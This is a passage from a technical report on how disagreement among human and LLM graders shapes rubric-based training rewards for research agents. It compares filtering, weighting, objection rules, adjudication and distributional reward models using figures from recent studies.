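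In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), rewriting the disputed clauses of a rubric made LLM judges agree more with one another but no more with human graders. A developer who keeps the items with the highest agreement between judges may therefore select items that models interpret the same way, even if human graders disagree with them.

Filtering for agreement can also remove checkable items. The benchmark in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) contains 624 deliberately difficult pairs of a statement and a citation. Because judges disagreed, the developers sent 263 decisions about the source's relevance and 115 about factual support to people for a final ruling. Dropping these cases instead would have removed more of the relevance decisions, which need more judgement, but also 18% of the decisions about factual support.

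*RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest case of developers keeping interpretation out of a score because judges disagree about it. Wang and colleagues derived 8,160 yes-or-no checkpoints from 3,079 Chinese financial reports. A typical one is whether a report on an oil company names comparable companies. Two LLM judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-luna, applied the checkpoints to 989 reports by ten agents and agreed on 85.4% of verdicts (kappa 0.71). The judges also applied ten general rules about the validity of arguments, for which the median kappa was only 0.16. Wang and colleagues therefore report the rules separately and score only completeness (whether the required analysis is present), so a report can get full marks for comparing an oil company with unsuitable rivals.

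The ten rules include factual accuracy as well as interpretation. The table shows six of them, with percent agreement calculated from the published counts.

| Rule | Cohen's kappa | Percent agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Key calculations can be checked | 0.29 | 73.6% |
| Causal claims are not overstated | 0.28 | 81.0% |
| The evidence supports the conclusion's scope and certainty | 0.22 | 85.8% |
| Facts and citations are accurate | 0.12 | 87.4% |
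| No necessary step of reasoning is missing | 0.10 | 86.5% |
| Sources are qualified for the claims made | 0.04 | 96.2% |

Measured by kappa, the judges agreed more on two interpretive questions, overstated causes and unsupported conclusions, than on the accuracy of facts and citations. This may be partly because they had no web access and could catch factual errors only from the text or general knowledge. What a filter removes would again depend on the statistic used. A threshold of 85% agreement would drop the first two rules in the table and keep the other four, although the first two have the highest kappas.

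The low agreement on these rules can't be attributed to interpretation alone. The checkpoints state exactly what counts as a pass, whereas each judge had to decide what "overstated" means in the rules. For a checkpoint, the judges also only had to check whether something was present, while for the rules they had to look for ten kinds of flaw in the passages on each question. One of the judges also used less reasoning effort on the rules than on the checkpoints. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap between 0.71 and 0.16.

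An item with a low kappa can still be useful. For the rule on whether the evidence supports the conclusion, the two judges often flagged different passages, but their flag rates for the ten agents had a correlation of 0.91. Much of their disagreement seems to have cancelled out over hundreds of questions. The correlation could also come from a shared bias, such as a tendency to find more faults in longer reports. Still, a filter based on kappa for individual verdicts would discard an item that may separate agents quite well.

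Some filters select items by whether experts agree that they belong in the rubric, not by whether experts agree that a given output satisfies them. HealthBench has 48,562 criteria, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), but only 34 are consensus criteria, which physicians endorsed as a group. Its consensus subset consists of the 3,671 examples to which at least one of these 34 applies (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025).

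Physicians still disagreed about grades when the criteria had been chosen by consensus. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) finds that physicians who applied the 34 criteria disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They passed 77% of responses, so chance alone would have produced disagreement in about 35% of cases, which makes kappa roughly 0.36. The selection also kept some criteria that need judgement. Those on hedging, which concern how a response handles uncertainty, are fairly close to interpretation, since a grader has to decide how much certainty the facts allow. They had the lowest disagreement of the seven groups (19.2%), and the criteria on seeking more context had the highest (30.0%).

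In *RubricsTree*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used the consensus subset for reinforcement learning because they considered it a reliable target. But they based the reward on their own set of over 100 yes-or-no items, so their results don't show what a reward based on the 34 criteria would do.

Other developers select items before grading. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several models each write a checklist for the same question, and another model merges the lists, keeping only items that most of them would include. This protects the reward from strange or mistaken items. It would also drop a useful item that only one model listed, such as whether an agent comparing two methods had tuned both equally.

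*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar step carried out by people. Two annotators independently write rubrics, and a senior reviewer keeps the criteria they agree on and removes "subjective, ambiguous, or non-essential items". The reviewer might remove value judgements, vague wording or real questions of interpretation, but the paper doesn't report how many of each. Some interpretation probably remains, because the rubrics have a category for reasoning and the benchmark deliberately includes responses with logical errors.

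### Dropping graders

A developer can also remove the people or models whose grades often differ from the rest. This works well against careless graders, but it can also remove a specialist who disagrees with the others because they miss flaws. In the earlier example, only one grader in five noticed the unsupported conclusion, and that grader's score lowered the mean by 0.8 points. Dropping that grader removes the penalty for that report and for all later reports with flaws that only this grader would have found.

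Wang and colleagues report that the vendor that collected the *HelpSteer2* ratings removed annotators who consistently had low agreement with others. Their data do not show how many of these annotators were careless and how many were stricter or better informed.

Screening graders before they start has a similar effect. Lv and colleagues settled on answers for 20 practice pairs of research reports after long discussion, then admitted only annotators who matched at least 80% of them. An annotator who matches 95% of the answers on pairs that differ in something checkable, but only half on pairs that differ in interpretation, would pass about 28% of the time if the practice round contained ten of each. The admitted annotators will therefore tend to share Lv and colleagues' views on interpretation, which is useful if those views are right.

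Even after screening, two admitted experts agreed on only 71.4% of pairs. The screening included a conversation with the lead annotator, in which a candidate could presumably explain an unusual choice. A developer who removes graders automatically, based only on their agreement rates, would not hear such explanations.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) studies comparisons made by ordinary chatbot users and keeps the 80% of users who seem most attentive, judging by how they choose between two models' responses. Careful users pick a usually better model more often than careless users do, but the method can't tell the two groups apart when the models are equally good. The same problem may arise when research graders judge interpretation. If two reports have arguments of similar quality, a careful grader's choices can look as random as those of someone who hardly read them, so grading records from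 such pairs are a poor basis for deciding which graders to drop.

### Weighting by reliability

Weighting removes less than a threshold because every item still counts. If the developer of the ten-item rubric weights each item by its kappa, the six checkable items have a total weight of 4.8 and the four interpretive items a total of 1. Interpretation then makes up 17% of the reward, compared with 40% with equal weights and zero with the threshold. An agent could still gain from a sound conclusion, but one checkable item would be worth about as much as three interpretive ones.

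Liu and colleagues weight judges by their confidence in each rating. They read the probabilities that a judge assigns to the ratings from 1 to 5 and calculate the expected rating and its variance. The judge's weight is then:

weight = 1 / (1 + variance)

If one judge is certain of a 4 and another is evenly split between 2 and 4, the weights are 1 and 0.5, and the combined rating is 3.67 instead of the unweighted average of 3.5. A judge who suspects a flaw in the argument therefore has less influence than one who never noticed it. Judges may be unsure more often about conclusions than about figures, but Liu and colleagues do not test this. On HealthBench, weighting alone scored 0.330, slightly below the best single judge, and it helped only when combined with the filter for split grades. Two simpler ways of using confidence left the model worse than before training.

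Another method weights each rubric item by how well it tracks the overall quality of an answer. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a model from educational testing, in which some exam questions separate strong students from weak ones better than others. If an answer has quality *z*, the probability that it passes an item is:

P(pass) = F(*a*(*z* − *b*))

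Here *b* is the difficulty of the item, *a* is how sharply the item separates good answers from bad ones, and F is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The reward is the value of *z* that best explains all the verdicts on an answer, given a starting assumption about how quality is distributed. Items with a small *a* have little influence on the reward.

This rewards agreement between items, not between graders, since a single LLM judge gives all the verdicts. The model assumes that every item measures the same underlying quality. If an agent's ability to draw sound conclusions is largely separate from its ability to get figures right, and most items concern figures, *z* will mostly reflect accuracy. The interpretive items will seem uninformative and lose weight, even if the judge applies them perfectly.

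In practice, the loss may be small. Yazdani and colleagues also tested a version in which every item had the same *a*. It predicted verdicts almost as well (79.4 against 79.5 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect), so the learned values of *a* seem to have made little difference to the estimate of quality. A model trained with the full method satisfied 1.7 percentage points more rubric items than one trained on the usual weighted sum, and 2.8 to 5.6 points more of the hard items in medicine and science. These gains come from one training run per method. Hard items are also not necessarily interpretive, since some may be hard because they ask for an obscure fact.

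## Ways to keep interpretation in the reward

A developer who wants the reward to depend more on interpretation can change how graders work, how their grades are combined, or what a reward model learns from those grades. Which change helps depends on why the graders disagree.

| Remedy | Disagreement it suits | Main cost | Tests on research outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores with fixed weights | Random error | More noise in the reward | None; tested on translation, maths and code |
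| One confirmed objection counts in full | A flaw that few graders notice | Someone must check every objection | Used at a conference and in training AI reviewers |
| Discussion or adjudication | A flaw that few graders notice, or different assumptions | Grading time and pressure to conform | Tested for agreement, not accuracy |
| Structured questions | Graders who consider different topics | A fixed form | Tested for agreement, without randomisation |
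| Checkable sub-questions | Different assumptions, or flaws that someone foresaw | Unforeseen flaws get through | Used to evaluate reports |
| Modelling the distribution of grades | Lasting differences in assumptions or standards | Several grades per output | None; tested mainly on chatbots |

Nobody appears to have tested any of these by training a research agent and then checking whether its conclusions became sounder.

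### Separate scores with fixed weights

Graders can score the checkable parts and the interpretation separately, and the developer can average each score over the graders before combining the two. In the earlier model, with shared variances of 0.8 for the checkable parts and 0.2 for the interpretation, averaging over five graders left variances of 0.84 and 0.36. Multiplying the averaged interpretive score by √(0.84/0.36) = 1.53 gives both scores the same spread.

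However, 0.16 of the 0.36 (44%) is still specific to individual graders, compared with 5% for the checkable score. The multiplication enlarges this part too. The table breaks down the resulting variance of the total.

| Interpretive score multiplied by | Shared, checkable | Shared, interpretive | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 1.53 | 47.6% | 27.8% | 24.6% |
| 2 | 35.1% | 35.1% | 29.8% |

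The extra noise is worth accepting if graders' errors are independent and the developer can afford longer training or more graders, because independent errors mostly slow training down. With 16 graders, differences between individual graders would account for only 20% of the interpretive variance. Rescaling is a poor choice if graders share a bias, such as a liking for long arguments, because the multiplier enlarges the bias and extra graders don't reduce it. Rescaling also leaves the penalty small for a flaw that one grader in five notices. In the earlier example, the unsupported conclusion would lower the report's score by 1.2 points instead of 0.8, while the failed test would still lower it by 4.

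The multiplier's effect also depends on whether the developer sets it once or recalculates it for every group of reports. Ichihara and colleagues recalculate it by dividing each reward by its standard deviation within the group. In one of their tests, an agent chose among 50 options and received three rewards that differed greatly in noise. Ordinary GRPO failed or was slow to learn from the two less noisy rewards, while the rescaled version learned from all three. But the noisiest reward also had the largest spread, so rescaling shrank it. Averaged interpretive grades have a smaller spread than accuracy scores and proportionally more noise, so rescaling would enlarge the noisier score. If all the reports in a group had equally sound conclusions, their interpretive grades would differ only by noise, and recalculating would give that noise as much influence as real differences in accuracy.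 Estimating the multiplier once, over a large batch, limits this problem.

Changing the reward weights may not be enough if one goal is much easier than another. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve maths problems within a length limit. Halving the weight of the length reward hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. On problems from AIME, a maths competition, accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of answers over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

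A developer could similarly reward accurate citations only when a grader judges the conclusion sound. This would be less reliable than the check Liu, Dong and colleagues used, which compared each maths answer with the correct one, because graders often pass unsound conclusions. If graders pass 95% of sound conclusions and 68% of unsound ones, as in the earlier example, accurate citations in a report with an unsound conclusion would still earn, on average, 72% as much reward as those in a report with a sound one.

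### One confirmed objection

When only one grader notices a flaw, averaging the scores divides the penalty by the number of graders, so the developer needs a different rule. NeurIPS had one in 2021 for the papers it sent to two committees. Beygelzimer and colleagues told authors that the conference would accept a paper if either committee recommended it, unless the other found a "fatal flaw", such as a hard-to-fix error in a major result. The program chairs made the final decision.

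The committees split on 203 papers, and the rule led to 92 acceptances that the conference would not otherwise have made. The conference rejected only four of the 203 (about 2%) for fatal flaws, including one that a committee had chosen for a spotlight. The committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal in two other papers, which the conference accepted on conditions the committees set jointly. Beygelzimer and colleagues don't report whether the four flaws were real on later inspection, or whether both committees missed flaws in other papers, so the results show that the rule is workable but don't establish its accuracy.

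A reward could work similarly. Any grader who deducts points for a serious fault has to describe it, and a checker examines the description. If the checker confirms the fault, the full deduction applies, however many graders noticed it. Suppose that each of five graders notices 32% of unsound conclusions and wrongly objects to 5% of sound ones, and that the checker confirms 90% of correct objections and 20% of false ones. If all these judgements are independent, the pass rates are as follows, where *J* is again the gap between the pass rates of good and bad outputs.

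| Rule | Sound conclusions that pass | Unsound conclusions that pass | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of five pass-or-fail grades | 95% on average | 68% on average | 0.27 |
| Majority vote | Almost all | 81% | 0.19 |
| Any objection fails the report | 77% | 15% | 0.63 |
| Any confirmed objection fails the report | 95% | 18% | 0.77 |

Even unchecked objections do better than the mean here, but they lose that advantage if false objections aren't kept rare. With 20 graders, 64% of sound conclusions would get at least one false objection.

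False objections may be much more common than 5%. *PaperCritic* has a dataset of 23,215 criticisms of machine-learning papers, about 62% written by people and the rest by a language model. Another model labelled 45.0% of all the criticisms "not sound", meaning it could not confirm the facts they relied on. Kim and colleagues' scientists accepted about nine in ten human criticisms, but the two results are hard to compare because the scientists were judging reviews for *Nature* journals and *PaperCritic* counts uncertain cases as not sound.

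The project also shows that criticisms get worse when nobody checks whether they are sound. It trains a small model to review papers and rewards it for the share of its criticisms that are good, meaning both sound and substantial, and for the share of known serious flaws it finds. When the researchers removed the reward for soundness, the share of good criticisms fell from 47.4% to 13.1%, while the share of flaws found hardly changed (51.4% and 53.0%). Claude Opus 5, which had no such training, found 73.8% of the flaws, but only 29.3% of its criticisms were good. A model like this could be useful for raising objections if someone else checks them. Checking them is also hard. When three experts rated whether 226 criticisms were sound, their ratings had an average correlation of only 0.64.

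Many conference decisions depend on a single reviewer's score. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) models acceptance at ICLR 2026 and estimates that about 30% of decisions would flip if one randomly chosen reviewer changed their rating by one level. *Decoupling Scores and Text* (2026) finds that a very low score can be decisive even when the average is near the acceptance threshold. A low score alone doesn't show whether the reviewer found a false proof or disliked the topic, so a reward should depend on the confirmed objection rather than the lowest score.

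Some training rewards already have a similar override. *CogEvol* (2026) trains models to generate educational pages and gives zero reward to any page with a disqualifying fault. Of 18 pages zeroed this way, a human rater scored 13 above zero, but the mean for all 18 was only 0.32 out of 5. The override was slightly too harsh, but the rater also thought these pages were very poor.

An objection rule works less well when graders disagree about assumptions. A grader who takes "generalises" to mean "on every kind of text" would object to most comparisons of two methods, and the checker would have to decide what the word means before confirming or dismissing the objection.

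### Discussion and adjudication

In the example with five graders, discussion could raise the penalty for the unsupported conclusion from 0.8 points to 4 if the grader who noticed it persuades the others, or reduce the penalty to zero if that grader gives in. The graders would agree perfectly in both cases, so agreement within a group after discussion can't show whether it made them more accurate.

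A more informative test of discussion is whether it brings separate groups closer together. At NeurIPS 2021, the correlation between the two committees' mean scores rose by only 0.011 after discussion. Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) reported a similar finding in *Panel discussion does not improve reliability of peer review for medical research grant proposals*. Both results concern overall merit, so discussion might still help with a narrower question, such as whether a conclusion follows.

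The stricter consensus ratings in the COVID-19 appraisal fit that idea, but no one knew the correct ratings. Researchers could test it by giving graders a mix of sound reports and reports with planted flaws, and recording each grader's verdict before and after discussion. If discussion improves accuracy, graders should fail more of the flawed reports afterward without failing more of the sound ones.

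Graders should probably exchange reasons early. Few NeurIPS chairs sided with the other committee after reading its reviews, and Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that opinions may be hard to change once formed.

Adjudication takes less time because a third grader reads only the reports on which the first two disagree. If each of the first two notices 32% of unsound conclusions, they disagree on 44% of the reports that have one. They both miss the problem in another 46%, which the adjudicator never sees. Even an adjudicator who was always right would therefore raise the share of unsound conclusions caught from 32% to only 54%. That is still better than dropping reports with split grades, as Liu and colleagues do, because a third opinion is most useful on those reports.

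### Structured questions

Graders may also disagree because they consider different things. A form with set questions can reduce such disagreement. In Elsevier's pilot of one, reviewers' recommendations matched for 41% of manuscripts, compared with 31% before. But Malički and Mehmani did not randomise the comparison, so other changes between 2021 and the pilot in August 2022 could also have contributed.

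Reviewers agreed more on recommendations, which combine every judgement a reviewer makes. There is no earlier figure for agreement on whether the data support the conclusions, so the form may have made recommendations more consistent without improving agreement on interpretation.

The form's clearer benefit is that it gets graders to give a verdict on the conclusion. About a third of the conventional reports in the pilot didn't mention the conclusion, and a developer reading such a report can't tell whether the reviewer found it sound or never thought about it. The form also took little extra writing, with a median of 161 words across the eight open questions. Reviewers could skip any question, but 92% answered them all.

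Malički and Mehmani have since revised the questions so that "yes" always means no change is needed. They also recommend multiple-choice answers, with one option that requires an explanation. For a reward, it would make sense to require an explanation whenever a grader rejects the conclusion, so that a checker can examine the grader's reasoning.

The wording of questions matters for LLM judges too. In *CogEvol*, the judge gave 91% of one model's pages the highest score for scientific correctness with the first prompts, but only 3% with rewritten prompts. The second set of scores varies more between pages, so an agent can learn more from it, provided the differences reflect real errors.

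### Checkable questions about the conclusion

A developer can also replace "Does the conclusion follow?" with narrower questions that graders can answer by a known procedure. For the report comparing methods A and B, a grader could check whether the agent tried as many settings for B as for A, and whether the conclusion mentions any kind of text that the agent didn't test. Graders then use the same assumptions and know where to look for flaws.

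A conclusion can be unsound even if each part of it passes the grader's checks. Suppose two agents report that text-message reminders reduce missed appointments. The first adjusts for the patients' ages, limits its claim to the clinics it studied, and compares its result with an earlier trial. However, these clinics had stopped texting patients who often missed appointments, so the group without reminders would have missed more appointments anyway. The second agent doesn't adjust for age, but its clinics sent reminders on randomly chosen days, so age is unlikely to explain the difference.

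| | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusts for age | Yes | No |
| Limits its claim to the clinics studied | Yes | Yes |
| Compares the result with an earlier trial | Yes | Yes |
| Reward based on the parts alone | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| The whole conclusion follows | No | Yes |
| Reward with half the weight on the whole conclusion | 0.50 | 0.83 |

Scoring only the sub-questions favours the wrong report. Adding a question about the whole conclusion corrects this, but only if graders answer it correctly. If 32% of them notice the problem in the first report and 5% wrongly reject the second report's conclusion, averaging their verdicts still puts the first report ahead, with a reward of 0.84 against 0.81. Failing the conclusion on any confirmed objection, with the pass rates calculated above, would give expected rewards of 0.59 for the first report and 0.81 for the second. The sub-questions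 therefore work best alongside an overall question and a rule that keeps a lone objection from being averaged away.

Splitting a judgement into parts doesn't necessarily make graders agree more. *PaperCritic* splits the quality of a criticism into whether it is sound, how directly it challenges one of the criticised paper's claims, and how badly it undermines that claim. The experts' ratings of these parts had average correlations of 0.64, 0.61 and 0.56, compared with 0.60 for the combined verdict. How badly a criticism undermines a claim is a narrower question than its overall quality, but answering it still takes judgement. Graders would probably agree much more on a count of the settings tried for each method.

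Han and colleagues apply the same idea to research reports through expert-written guidance, but they use it only to evaluate reports, not to train agents. Training adds a further risk, because an agent rewarded for adjusting for age may learn to do so in every report, even when age is irrelevant.

### Modelling the distribution of grades

The remaining remedy is to train a reward model to predict the whole spread of grades instead of only the mean. The simplest version predicts a mean *r* and a standard deviation *s* for each output. If the grades follow a normal distribution, the probability that a grader prefers report A to report B is:

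P(A preferred) = Φ((*r*(A) − *r*(B)) / √(*s*(A)² + *s*(B)²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that comparisons alone can't determine both *r* and *s*. For example, doubling every *r* and every *s* leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

One solution is to add two yes-or-no labels to each output, one for whether its quality exceeds a low bar and one for whether it exceeds a high bar. Suppose the bars are 4 and 8 on a ten-point scale and scores are normally distributed. If 80% of graders put a report above 4 and 20% put it above 8, its mean is 6 and its standard deviation is about 2.4. If the shares are 98% and 2%, the mean is still 6 but the standard deviation is about 1. The labels can therefore distinguish reports that have the same mean but different levels of disagreement among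 graders.

With the extra labels, reward models trained on the MultiPref dataset scored 78.4% to 82.1% on RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. But on a second test of human preferences, two of the versions scored 56.3% and 58.2%, below the ordinary model's 59.3%. The extra labels came from other reward models or LLM judges, not from the annotators, so some of the gain may come from the information those labels add rather than from modelling disagreement.

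For each response, the model in *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) generates 32 plausible scores, each by starting with random noise and turning it step by step into a score. The model doesn't assume any particular shape for the distribution, so the scores can form two separate clusters, which a normal distribution can't represent. Such clusters are common in human ratings. In the HelpSteer2 data, 24% of responses had both low and high ratings for helpfulness.

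The predicted distributions matched people's helpfulness ratings better than simple alternatives did. For correctness ratings, using the same overall distribution for every response fitted slightly better by two of three measures. Separate clusters in a predicted distribution are only a rough sign of human disagreement. The model predicted them for 63% of responses that received both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 38% of responses whose helpfulness ratings differed by at most one point.

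A chatbot trained with this reward model scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 73.6 and 71.5 for chatbots trained with two ordinary reward models. However, Wang, He and colleagues mainly used the mean of the predicted scores as the reward, so a lone objection again lowers the reward by only a fraction of its size. They also tested subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean when choosing the best of several responses, but this improved results by less than 0.4 points.

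Using a low percentile of the grades as the reward would preserve a lone objection better than the mean would. If one grader in five deducts four points for an unsupported conclusion, the mean loss is 0.8, but the loss at the 10th percentile is the full 4. A model that assumes a normal distribution would put the loss at that percentile at about 2.9. Fang and colleagues found that choosing responses by lower percentiles gave better results, although another reward model judged the quality. The drawback, as with unchecked objections, is that one careless grader in five would have as much effect as one who found a real flaw. With a normal distribution, an unusually *high* grade also lowers the percentile by increasing the spread.

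*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead trains a set of reward functions so that, for each pair of responses, the share of functions that score one response higher matches the share of annotators who preferred it. A separate model is then trained with each function. This suits lasting differences in values or assumptions, but it would handle missed flaws poorly. If four in five graders overlook unsupported conclusions, four in five of the resulting agents might learn to write them.

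Predicted spread may also not measure disagreement between graders. *Z-Reward* (2026), which scores images, describes its distribution as the model's uncertainty, not as the observed spread of annotators' scores. Reward models tend to be least reliable on responses that graders disagree about, which is where they would be most useful here. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) finds that the scores of reward models and LLM judges match human ratings less well on such responses.

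Conference reviews could provide data for a test on research. *DeepInstructor* (2026) reports that 33.9% of 112,001 pairs of ICLR reviewers gave the same overall score, and that the highest and lowest scores were at least 4 points apart for 51.7% of papers. Overall scores include value judgements, but ICLR also collects separate scores for soundness. The 2026 conference had 75,859 reviews of 19,494 submissions, or about four per paper. Four scores are too few to show whether a single low soundness score came from a careless reviewer or from the only one who found a flaw, so a developer would also need the written reviews.
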